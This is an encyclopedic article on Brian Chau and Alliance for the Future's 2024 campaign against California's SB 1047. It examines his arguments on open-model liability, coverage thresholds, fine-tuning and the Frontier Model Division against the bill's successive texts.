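# Brian Chau, From the New World and the campaign against California's SB 1047

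## The bill and Chau's campaign against it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies training the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February. Both houses of the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports that no other state's AI bill had caused so much argument. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Anthropic, which the bill would also have regulated, gave it measured support.

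Brian Chau campaigned against the bill in his Substack newsletter, From the New World, and as director of Alliance for the Future (AFTF), a new Washington nonprofit opposed to AI regulation. He argued that the bill would make developers responsible for what other people did with openly published models, and that it would put start-ups as well as large companies under an unelected agency. He described its backers as extremists who expected AI to wipe out humanity.

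### What the bill required

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by an AI model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harms of similar gravity also counted. Most of the duties fell on developers of "covered models". In June 2024 these were chiefly models whose training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and cost more than $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June. Earlier versions of the bill defined them differently.

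Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build the means for a "full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol stating which tests the developer would run and under what conditions it would shut the model down. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and, if so, put safeguards in place. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so it did not extend to copies of an open model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on other people's machines. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut that training down.

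The final text kept most of this. According to Kohler, it would have required developers to take "reasonable care", publish a redacted protocol, send it to the state attorney general and hire an outside auditor every year. The attorney general could have sued for damages or a court order, and for civil penalties in limited circumstances such as actual harm to people or property.

Wiener had put forward an earlier bill on the subject, SB 294, in September 2023. The Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the course of its successor:

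| Date in 2024 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 21 May | The Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 15 August | Wiener amends it heavily, removing the proposed Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes it, 48–16; the Senate then approves the amended text, 30–9 |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it |

The bill became a national story with the Assembly vote. Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*, reported that it had cleared a critical hurdle. The governor then had a month to decide. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports his complaint that a law aimed only at large, expensive models could create a "false sense of security".

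### Chau and Alliance for the Future

Chau was a competition programmer before he moved into AI policy. The *About Us* page of Alliance for the Future (AFTF) lists a background in pure mathematics, international awards in computer science and a past job as a machine-learning engineer. He also hosted a podcast under the newsletter's name. By early 2024 he had founded AFTF and become its executive director.

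Alliance for the Future published its founding manifesto in Chau's newsletter, describing itself as a group of entrepreneurs, technologists and policy experts who had "banded together to oppose the escalating panic around AI". Perry Metzger, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, chaired the board. Its other members were Jon Askonas, who teaches politics at the Catholic University of America, and Guillaume Verdon, head of the AI hardware start-up Extropic. Verdon is better known as a founder of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that advocates developing technology, above all AI, as fast as possible and opposes regulating it.

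AFTF was a 501(c)(4), the American tax category for "social welfare" organisations, which may lobby far more freely than ordinary charities and do not have to disclose their donors publicly. The manifesto closes with an appeal for donations but names no funders, and who paid for the campaign remains unknown. That matters a little more because Chau made the other side's donors a large part of his case.

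The manifesto already contains most of Chau's later objections to SB 1047 in general form. It treats AI as a process closer to mathematics or a programming language than to a product, so Chau concludes that the law should punish the person who uses software to commit fraud, not the software's author. It describes new agencies and licensing schemes as tools that established companies use to lock out competitors. It also defends open models on economic grounds, because training one can cost tens of millions of dollars in hardware, but others can then adapt the result without paying that cost again.

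Chau was not afraid of AI escaping human control. On the podcast of the Center for the Study of Partisanship and Ideology, a think tank, he argued that many who write about the danger reason from flawed analogies and know little about the underlying technology. In an article for AFTF, he also argued that machine learning was running into diminishing returns. He feared instead that regulation might stop AI, as he believed it had stopped nuclear power, and that people would lose the gains he expected in software and biotechnology. Upstream's *Brian Chau on Spreading Informed AI Optimism* (2024), a podcast episode from April, presented his work in Washington as an effort to spread this optimism.

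The charge of ignorance is true of some of the people he had in mind, but clearly not of others. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning, supported the bill, and Bengio called it "a bare minimum for effective regulation". Diminishing returns are a better argument because they can be measured. But even if each improvement costs more than the last, a dangerous system may still arrive, only later and at a higher price, and models have improved quickly since he wrote.

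The AI newsletter Transformer reported on Chau's public statements about race, women and transgender people in *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks*. It said he did not respond to its request for comment.

### The campaign, from April to October

Chau's first known move against the bill was a thread on X in April, in which he said the legislature had "fast tracked" it. Transformer reported that Wiener rejected this claim, and the legislative calendar supports him. SB 1047 moved at the usual pace for California bills, which are generally introduced by the middle of February, leave their first house by late May and clear the second by the end of August.

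The main text of the campaign followed on 5 June, two weeks after the Senate vote. "Block SB 1047", a post in From the New World, makes its case in a sentence, a paragraph, an essay and a reading list. In its shortest form, it argues that the bill would entrench large companies and hand control to "unelected decels" (slang for people who want to slow technology down). At greater length, it presents the argument about open models, replies to Wiener's assurance that start-ups had nothing to fear, and offers an alternative in Senator Chuck Schumer's roadmap, which put funding AI research ahead of restricting it. The post was for general readers but was aimed at the Assembly vote due in August. It opens with a notice to readers in Washington that Chau would soon be "off in California".

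The reading list shows that other people had done much of the detailed work. Besides two of Chau's own threads, it links to analyses from the Context Fund, the AI company Answer.AI, the R Street Institute and the Foundation for American Innovation, where Askonas was a senior fellow. The timing was also awkward, because Wiener amended the bill on the date of the post. Within two weeks, the Assembly committee was proposing to remove the "limited duty exemption", the relief for developers who certified their models as safe. Chau had built his warning about perjury around that exemption.

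AFTF used rougher language in its own call to action, which warned of an "unaccountable Frontier Model Division" with "police powers" and of developers going to jail for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Transformer called these claims false. The committee's analysis supports Transformer on police powers. The Division would have reviewed certifications, accredited auditors and advised the attorney general, who alone could take a developer to court under the bill. The jail claim had a thin basis in the perjury clause, which applied to lying to the state in a certification, not to doing research.

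In *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Chau warned a national audience of unintended consequences for the whole country. The article gave his AFTF title, and its headline combined two themes of the campaign, the size of the opposition and the apocalyptic beliefs of the bill's supporters.

That opposition was large, and AFTF was a modest part of it. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a page by the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, lists AFTF among the industry groups against the bill, along with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and several trade associations. It also lists two "issue experts": Metzger, described as a computer scientist, and Askonas, under his title at the Foundation for American Innovation. The page does not mention either man's place on AFTF's small board,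 so anyone counting the names would count that board three times.

After the mid-August amendments, Chau wrote *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* for From the New World. It was partly meant for start-up founders, and it addressed them in terms of product launches and momentum. He conceded that the bill had "genuinely improved in some ways", above all on criminal liability, but said it had only gone from nuking Silicon Valley three times to nuking it twice. He wrote that Wiener had deliberately held back simple fixes until August so that late good news would change the story before the vote.

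The complaint about timing is partly right. The perjury penalty and the Division, which Chau had attacked hardest, stayed in the bill until August. But Wiener had already amended the bill in June, and negotiation with Anthropic explains the August changes more simply than a publicity plan does. Anthropic had proposed amendments, and Wiener adopted some of them. He had good reason to settle late, because he was bargaining with a company that might come to support his bill.

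After the bill reached Governor Newsom, opponents asked him to veto it in an *Open Letter*, which Chau signed. On 16 September the letter had 228 signatures, though at least four people appear twice. The first three names are Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, all professors at the University of California, Berkeley. Yann LeCun signed as a professor at New York University, and seven people signed from Black Forest Labs, which publishes open image models. Other signatories included many start-up founders, investors from a16z, individual employees of Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and several staff from free-market think tanks. Verdon is number 21 on the list and Chau is number 102. Chau's message to the governor reads: "Protect the open research, open development, and open distribution of cutting-edge software!"

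The letter is much milder than anything he wrote alone. Its signatories say they are "all for thoughtful regulation of AI" as long as it is based on evidence and makes AI safer in practice. They object that SB 1047 would stifle open-source development and discourage investment and small business. The letter doesn't mention human extinction or the bill's donors, which is presumably part of why a Berkeley professor and a founder of effective accelerationism both signed it.

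Chau published his last piece on the bill, "Need to Know", in From the New World in the days after the veto. It reads like a briefing for people who had not followed the fight closely. Chau listed facts, included some quotations and links on what might come next, and then argued at greater length about liability for modified models. He stressed that the opposition had been bipartisan, and quoted AFTF's official statement that even in a divided country people could "put aside partisan politics to grow the pie for everyone".

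Chau's influence on the result is doubtful. *A victory for innovation and open source*, a letter by the Stanford computer scientist and Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng, names nine people who helped to defeat the bill or supported the veto. They include LeCun, Chris Lengerich of the Context Fund, the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and the investor Marc Andreessen. Chau is not among them, though Ng adds that there were far too many others to name. Kohler's survey of the two camps, written while Newsom was still deciding, mentions neither Chau nor AFTF. Chau is more useful as a guide to the arguments against the bill than as an explanation of the veto, because he put nearly all of them in one place and in their strongest terms.

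Chau has since left AFTF, which now lists him as its former executive director and the author of a newsletter called AI Pluralism. Its work has moved from the California bill to state AI laws in general, and it joined a coalition led by Americans for Prosperity that asked Congress to temporarily override some of those laws.

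## Liability for what others do with an open model

Chau's main objection to SB 1047, which he developed over several posts, was that it would make anyone who published an open model liable for what strangers did with it. He held that the law should punish people for harmful acts and leave the makers of tools alone. SB 1047 broke with that rule because its duties covered copies, modifications and combinations of a model as well as the model itself, and a developer who publishes a model cannot control any of these. He argued that this would make publishing too risky, and warned in From the New World that start-ups building on other people's models would have far fewer to choose from.

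### Acts and tools

The principle comes from the manifesto of Alliance for the Future, which gives two examples. If someone writes a program in C++ to defraud people, the courts punish that person, not the inventors of C++ or its other users. If someone runs a scam by email, the courts punish the scammer, not the company whose server carried the message or the inventor of the email protocol.

The C++ example shows why nobody could offer a general-purpose tool if its inventor were liable for every crime committed with it. But C++ only gives a hacker a way to write instructions, and the hacker still has to know what to attack and how. SB 1047 was about models that might supply that knowledge or do the work themselves, so the comparison suits a model that drafts ordinary prose much better than one that could help an amateur make a pathogen. The bill's safety duties fell on the developer of a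 particular, very large model, rather than on programmers in general as the manifesto's phrase "collective punishment" might suggest.

The email example mixes two cases. A company that runs an email server can close a fraudster's account, but the inventor of the email protocol can do nothing about him. A company that keeps its model on its own servers is like the email company, while one that publishes its model is like the inventor. Chau had found a real difference between closed and open models, though he did not explain it.

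After the veto, Chau wrote in From the New World that a carmaker is liable when a fault kills the driver, but not when a customer uses the car for "vehicular homicide". He thus accepted that makers are liable for defective products. But the comparison doesn't settle whether a model that gives a stranger usable weapon instructions is defective or merely misused, which is what the two sides disagreed about. Carmakers also have to certify that their cars meet federal safety standards before selling them, and most of SB 1047's duties similarly required tests and plans before a model's release.

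Chau also argued that holding a developer liable for modifications is like punishing a carmaker when someone mounts a machine gun on a car and goes around shooting people. He added that a modification can introduce sensitive or even classified data that the original model never contained, at almost no cost. That is a good argument against blaming a developer for a danger that somebody else created. But many modifications only strip out a safeguard and expose an ability that the developer had trained into the model. That is more like selling a car with the gun already installed behind a flimsy lock. The machine gun is also a poor example for a principle about punishing acts rather than restricting tools, since federal law has barred American civilians from owning newly made machine guns since 1986.

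Chau's alternative was to "punish those who actually commit the crime". That works best when the courts can catch the culprit, who can then pay for the damage. Somebody who kills thousands of people may be dead or abroad, and hardly any criminal could repay $500 million. Chau did not address damage by a model acting with little human supervision, which the bill also covered and where there might be no criminal to punish.

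### The harmless email

Chau argued that a developer could be liable if its AI model wrote a harmless introductory email and someone then sent that email with a link to malware, because the model would be working "in combination with malicious software". He quoted the bill's definition of a derivative model accurately but stopped before its exclusions, which covered independently trained models and, from the day of his post, heavily modified ones.

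The table compares the 5 June text of SB 1047 with the final text on the points that determine liability for what others do with an open model.

| Point | 5 June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations | A derivative model includes a model combined with other software | A covered model derivative includes a copy of a covered model combined with other software |
| Harm from a cyberattack | At least $500 million of damage through attacks on critical infrastructure | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it |
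| The model's contribution | The harm must be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model | The model must cause or "materially enable" the harm |
| The developer's duty | Reasonable assurance and reasonable safeguards | Reasonable care |

Under the June text, almost every email scam would have caused too little harm to count. Even if the malware hit an electricity company and blacked out a region, it is doubtful that the attacker would have made a derivative model. The definition covered combining the model itself with software, and he combined only a few sentences of its output with a link. A program that used the model to write and send thousands of messages would fit the definition better. But the attack would still fail the test of being significantly harder without the model, because anyone can write an introductory email. The California Senate Judiciary Committee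 had described the same test in its analysis of an earlier version, so this protection was not new in June.

Chau's reading has some support in the June text, in a clause he did not cite. The test of difficulty was part of the definition of "hazardous capability", but one duty did not use that term. It required developers, before release, to put in place reasonable safeguards to stop anyone using the model to create "a derivative model that is used to cause a critical harm". Taken alone, that wording could cover the automated email program. Liability was still only a remote possibility, because the attorney general would have had to show that the developer lacked reasonable safeguards, and it is hard to think of a reasonable safeguard against polite emails. A developer whose model had no hazardous capability could also have avoided this duty by claiming the limited duty exemption.

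By August that risk had practically gone. The model in Chau's example neither carries out the cyberattack nor gives instructions for it. The final text also excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to that software's ability to cause the harm. An email that any clerk could write is a weak basis for a claim, even if one could argue that it helped deliver the malware. The answer would change if, instead of writing a harmless email, the model had picked out the staff, tailored a message to each of them and run the break-in.

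The bill's exclusions weaken Chau's machine-gun argument less than they weaken his email. The final text excluded harms that the developer's creation or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin explained on behalf of the CAIS Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, that a developer would not be responsible if an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch and the published one didn't help. But covered models cost more than $100 million to train, so hardly any attacker could build one from scratch. If someone took a published model and trained it on secret weapons data, the publication would usually have helped, and the developer would have had to rely on having taken reasonable care. Chau wrote his machine-gun passage after the exclusions were in the bill but mentioned none of them.

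### Shutdown, fine-tuning and the standard of care

Wiener changed the bill in three ways that mattered to people who publish models. The first change was to the shutdown duty. Until 5 June, a "full shutdown" meant stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". Read literally, that could include anyone who had downloaded the model, so no publisher could have complied. The June text replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster.

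The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then told the open-source community that it could "rest easy", because downloaded models would not contain a kill switch. But in its summary of the next draft, the committee listed "a covered model" among the things to be shut down without specifying whose model. The final text resolved this by adding "controlled by a developer". In August Fei-Fei Li was still warning that a kill switch would hold back students and researchers, according to CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service. Her objection fits the bill as it stood before June much better than the version that passed. When Wiener returned in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53, the committee proposed only that developers disclose whether they could shut a model down.

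The dispute over fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, was about when a modified model becomes the responsibility of the person who modified it. As of 5 June, the bill shifted responsibility when fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. Later in June, the Assembly committee's version set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, and in August Wiener added a minimum cost of $10 million. The final text required both the computing threshold and the minimum cost. A fixed computing threshold helps the original developer more as models grow, because it becomes a smaller share of the original training. It equals 30 percent of the computation for a model trained with 10^26 operations, but only 3 percent for one trained with ten times as many.

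Calvin presented the $10 million minimum as a protection for the open-source ecosystem. It did protect people who modified models, because anyone who spent less had no duties as a developer. But the original developer remained responsible for any modified version that fell below the bill's thresholds. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then the computing threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, so a company could spend $25 million altering a published model without legally becoming its developer.

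The Assembly committee doubted whether any developer could guarantee a model's safety across so much further training. It cited leaked specifications according to which OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. It also cited OpenAI's statement that its models began to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of the GPT-4 figure. The committee's answer was to let a state body revise the threshold from 2027, which would not have helped a developer deciding whether to publish before then. Although the committee supported the bill, its comparison is the best evidence for Chau's claim that publishers cannot control modifications.

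Read literally, the final definition counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million but stayed under the computing limit. This leaves out cheap fine-tunes, which are the ones at issue, and looks like a drafting mistake. A court might still have held that the original model had enabled the harm, even if those copies were not derivatives.

The standard of care changed most. In the version the Senate passed in May, a developer seeking the limited duty exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The developer also had to take later modifications into account. That would have been very hard to show for an open model, since it takes little fine-tuning to change one. The June text instead required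 "reasonable assurance", which explicitly did not mean full or practical certainty. In August Wiener changed the wording to "reasonable care", which Calvin described as what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation.

Even after the change to "reasonable care", the final text barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm. A company that took every available precaution could still have to keep a model closed if the remaining risk was too high. This was probably the most important sentence in the bill for open models, because a publisher cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

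In early July, Chau told readers of From the New World that Wiener's latest amendments, made in June, "make the bill worse", but he didn't say how. The amendments had improved the bill for open models on the shutdown duty and the standard of care. He would have had a stronger case about the loss of the limited duty exemption.

### What existing law already did

Chau argued that companies already face liability, which "negates any need" for new rules. The bill's defenders agreed that liability already existed but still saw a need for new rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that reasonable care is the default standard in common law and that the bill would not require anyone to prove a model safe or prevent every harm. California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, so an injured person could try to sue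 a careless AI developer with or without SB 1047. Such a claim can be hard to win when a criminal's deliberate act comes between the developer's carelessness and the injury.

If the standard was the same, the bill's effect came from its enforcement rules and the timing of its duties. Under the final text, reproduced in the AI policy database AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the attorney general could seek a penalty where a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. The penalty could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeated violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, a first penalty could reach $10 million. Damages were separate and had no stated limit. The developer would also have owed its duties before anyone was hurt, whereas ordinary negligence law enforces such duties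 only afterwards.

Harm alone was not enough for liability. The state had to prove a violation of the bill, so Chau went too far when he wrote that SB 1047 would "punish publishers" for how others modified their models. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, Ari Kagan, a consultant working with Wiener, called the enforcement "extremely light-touch" because the attorney general's office could pursue only very important cases. That is some reassurance to a start-up, but less to the publisher of a model that had just played a part in a disaster, because that case would be important enough to pursue.

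Chau missed a clause that directly affected open-source licensing. Open-source licences usually state that the author accepts no liability for what happens to the software's users. The bill's final text voided any contract term that waived liability for a violation of the bill or shifted it to users in exchange for access. A company could still have published a model under such a licence, but the disclaimer would not have protected it from the attorney general.

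Defenders also stressed how few companies the bill covered. Mowshowitz wrote that it did not apply to anyone who spent less than $100 million on training and less than $10 million on fine-tuning, apart from some whistleblower rules and the duties of large computing clusters. Earlier, in *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047*, he had pointed out that most open models are derivatives, which carry no duties of their own. If a start-up builds on Meta's Llama, Meta is responsible for safety. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, published by SafeSecureAI, a site backing the bill, adds that developers could still publish covered models after testing them.

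These are good answers to a start-up afraid of being sued, but Chau's point was about the supply of open models. A start-up with no obligations under the bill still depends on the willingness of companies like Meta to publish their models, and the bill put the whole burden on those companies. The loss would have been limited to the largest models, since developers could still freely publish anything below the computing threshold. In June 2024 the Assembly committee put the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of that threshold, so the argument was about future open models, not existing ones.

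A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, defended strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, on the grounds that developers will still profit after paying for the harm if AI creates more value than harm. That argument works for a company that sells access to its model, but a company that gives its model away collects little of the value other people create with it, so the same damages would discourage it more. SB 1047 stopped well short of strict liability, but any rule that makes publishers of models pay for harm creates a weaker form of this imbalance.

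### Critics who shared the worry

Some people who agreed with Chau about open models had little else in common with him. Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat, wrote to the speaker of the Assembly on 19 August, after the main amendments (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They praised several changes but still thought that the bill would push developers towards closed models, and that the science of testing models was too immature to support such a law. For chemical and biological weapons, they preferred federal control of the physical materials and equipment.

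They also argued that the bill could not work, because developers would publish dangerous derivatives in another state and Californians would download them. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the bill defined a developer by the training of a covered model and did not specify where the training had to take place. A developer who moved to Texas would not clearly have escaped it. The argument is stronger for a publisher in a country that ignored California's courts.

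Universities and open-source groups had more practical concerns. Li called the restrictions a "death knell" for academic AI, because students need models they can open up and study. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that build or host open software and models, told Wiener on 8 August that they supported responsible development but that the bill needed significant improvement to avoid harming their community. Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* objected to vague words in the bill, such as "reasonable" and "appropriate". Developers wouldn't know what these words meant until a jury decided at trial, so few, if any, would risk an open release. Negligence law has always relied on such words, but other industries have decades of cases and customs to clarify their meaning, while AI developers had almost none.

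Dean Ball, who writes the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, made the most careful version of the objection. Anthropic's proposed amendments, as he read them, would have made a developer's liability depend largely on the quality of its safety plan. The final bill made the plan only one factor for a court to consider. He feared that after a catastrophe this would amount to strict liability, especially for open models. The text partly supports him, since it describes the quality of the plan and the developer's record in following it as "relevant but not conclusive". But a careful developer could still have cited its care as a defence, which strict liability does not allow.

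Ball also pointed out that developers would have to tell the attorney general every year how their safety plans might fall short. He argued that a company releasing an open model would have to sign an admission that the model was less secure than a closed one, which could later be used against the company. The clause is in the final text and applied to all covered models, but developers with no control over downloaded copies would have had the most shortcomings to report.

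Ball drew a comparison with the Macintosh of 1984. If the law had made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm done with their machines, he wrote, the industry would have turned out worse. Like Chau's comparison with cars, this leaves out the need to prove that the manufacturer had failed in a duty. Ball also said, as Chau did not, that if models became so dangerous that publishing them was reckless, a law like SB 1047 would be among the lightest ways to respond. He opposed the bill because he saw no evidence that this had happened, and he promised to change his mind if it did.

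## Which developers were covered, and the Frontier Model Division

SB 1047's duties for developers applied only to those with covered models, so the bill's effect on start-ups depended on which models it covered. Chau argued that it would cover more companies every year. Those companies would answer to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and he warned that their developers could go to prison.

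### The coverage test

The version the Senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also covered any model trained with enough computing power to match what a 10^26 FLOP model could do in 2024, as measured by commonly used benchmarks (standard tests of ability).

Chau objected to both in From the New World. Computing power gets cheaper, so a company that spent the same amount every year would train larger and larger models and eventually cross a fixed threshold. A start-up that trained more efficiently might stay below the threshold, but the bill would still cover its model if it performed as well as the large ones. He also complained that the bill did not name the benchmarks.

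He was right about the May text on all three points. The benchmark test was the worse problem for start-ups because it tied coverage to 2024 performance levels. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same performance, so the test could have covered cheaper models every year.

Wiener removed that test on the day Chau's post appeared. The 5 June text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* kept the computing threshold and added the $100 million cost test, measured at average cloud prices. Salaries and data did not count towards the total, and the dollar figure would rise with inflation from 2026.

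The cost condition matters more over time. Suppose 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million today and the price halves every two years. In four years, the same training would cost $25 million and fall outside the law. The table shows a company that spends $60 million on each training run.

| Years from now | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | What $60 million buys | Covered by computing power alone | Covered once cost also counts |
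|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP | No | No |
| 2 | $50 million | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | No |
| 4 | $25 million | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | No |

This is the company Chau was worried about, and the June text did not cover it while its budget stayed below the limit. The starting price in the example is realistic. *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, gives a rough estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying the model cost "a few $10M's". If that means $20 million to $40 million, 10^26 FLOP would have cost between about $55 million and $110 million at the same rate.

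Under the cost test, a model that needed safety testing in 2024 would be exempt four years later, even though it would be just as dangerous and many more developers could afford to train it. For this reason, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the legislature might have to change the $100 million figure. The committee was also unsure about the 10^26 FLOP threshold, because better data and design might make a model trained with a tenth of that compute dangerous, or models above the threshold might turn out to be harmless. For SB 53, Wiener kept a computing threshold but reserved the fullest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the committee.

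Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, says that potentially the most widespread misrepresentation was that the bill directly applied to small businesses, start-ups and academics. This is fair to critics who wrote after June but less fair to those who were reading the May text, because the commentary describes the original test as based only on computing power and leaves out the benchmarks.

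Chau kept making the same argument after the coverage test changed. In August he told readers of From the New World that the bill would fine researchers "enough to bankrupt any individual or small company". But the maximum fine was a share of a developer's computing costs, and the bill's cost thresholds excluded individuals and small companies.

### Chau's forecast

In June 2024 Chau predicted that, if models kept growing at the same rate, the bill would probably apply to at least one model released within a year and to "a wide range of models in roughly four years". By computing power, the first part of his prediction came true in about eight months. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. xAI was less than two years old and in that sense a start-up, but it was also one of the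 best-funded companies in the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reports that xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had urged California to pass the bill.

The second part of the forecast runs until mid-2028. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2027 were about 10 and 80. Even in the low scenario, Chau's "wide range" would be a reasonable description by 2028.

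These are counts of models, and one large company can train several. They also leave out the cost test. If prices had halved every two years since Chau wrote, a model would need about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to reach $100 million at the start of 2027, so some of the 30 would not be covered. Chau was right that coverage would grow, but the main reason was that large companies were spending more. Cheaper computing power, the reason he gave, would not by itself have brought anyone under the bill after 5 June.

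### The limited duty exemption

On 5 June the bill still offered developers two routes, and both involved a sworn statement to the Division. The limited duty exemption was the shorter one. Before training a model, a developer could determine that it would not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, even if others modified it. One way to show this was to establish that the new model would be no more capable than an existing model that was plainly harmless and too small for the bill to cover. Once the developer certified its reasons to the Division under penalty of perjury, it was exempt from most of the bill's duties.

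A developer without the exemption had to carry out all the safety duties and send the Division its safety protocol. Every year its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to certify that the company was complying, again under penalty of perjury.

Chau presented this as a choice between risking a felony charge and spending "months to years" on "compliance applications". He overlooked that the longer route also had a perjury clause, so a developer could not avoid that risk by turning down the exemption. He was also wrong about the applications, because developers certified their own compliance and the Division had no power to approve or refuse a model.

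The California Chamber of Commerce made a better objection, which the Assembly committee quoted. It argued that a developer had to judge what a model could do before training it, but could test it only afterward. The Chamber concluded that nobody would be able to train a frontier model. That was an exaggeration, because a developer could train the model under the full duties and claim the exemption later.

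The committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it in June. It also argued that if the bill assumed models above a certain size were risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them, a reason developers liked less. After that, every developer of a covered model had the full set of duties, and the perjury clause stayed in the bill.

### What the Division could do

The Division began as an office within the state's Department of Technology. In June the Assembly committee moved it to the Government Operations Agency and placed a five-member Board of Frontier Models above it. Under the 3 July text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the Division would review certifications and publish summaries of them, advise the attorney general, and write safety guidance. It would also collect reports of safety incidents, which developers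 would have to send within 72 hours, and publish them without names.

Chau wrote that the Frontier Model Division's officials would have "broad powers to direct criminal liability and change regulatory standards at will". His worry about standards was reasonable at the time. The 5 June text required developers without an exemption to "implement all covered guidance", which included any guidance the Division issued. By July they only had to "consider" it. This change greatly reduced the Division's power well before the August amendments.

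In Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, Dean Ball warned that the Division could use its power over the coverage test to bring more models under its own control. That was possible under the May text, which had no cost test. The June text let the Division change the computing threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million cost threshold. As long as 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million or less, any training run that costs more than $100 million has already passed 10^26 FLOP, so the Division could hardly have covered more models by lowering the computing threshold, though it could have exempted some by raising it. Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point about the final text. Fine-tuned models were an exception until August, because the bill set no minimum cost for them.

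The Division would also have charged fees, which Chau listed among the burdens on developers. The July text capped the fees at the reasonable cost of running the Division, and the legislature would have had to approve any spending of them. Ball guessed that filing a certification would cost tens of thousands of dollars or more. That is little to a company that has just spent $100 million on computing power, although only one or two companies might have had to share the Division's entire cost in the first years.

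Ball also gave the strongest argument for Chau's phrase about criminal liability. The Division was to draft model jury instructions, which are guidance on what jurors must decide and what to consider. Ball thought these were for perjury trials, which would have let the Division influence what counted as lying. In the July text, however, they were for civil cases about the bill's safety duties, and the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, could reject them.

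This arrangement still gave reason for concern because the same office would have written the safety guidance, advised the attorney general on whether a developer had broken the law, and proposed how a jury should judge that developer.

### "Police powers" and jail

The Division could not arrest, search, fine or sue anyone. AFTF's call to action said it would have "police powers", which Transformer rightly called false. Under the July text, even a court could order a developer to shut down or delete a model only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. American lawyers also use "police power" for a state's general authority to protect health and safety, but AFTF cannot have meant that, since it went on to warn that the Division could throw developers in jail. AFTF also exaggerated when it called the Division "unaccountable", because from June the Division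 answered to a board whose executive officer the governor could dismiss at will.

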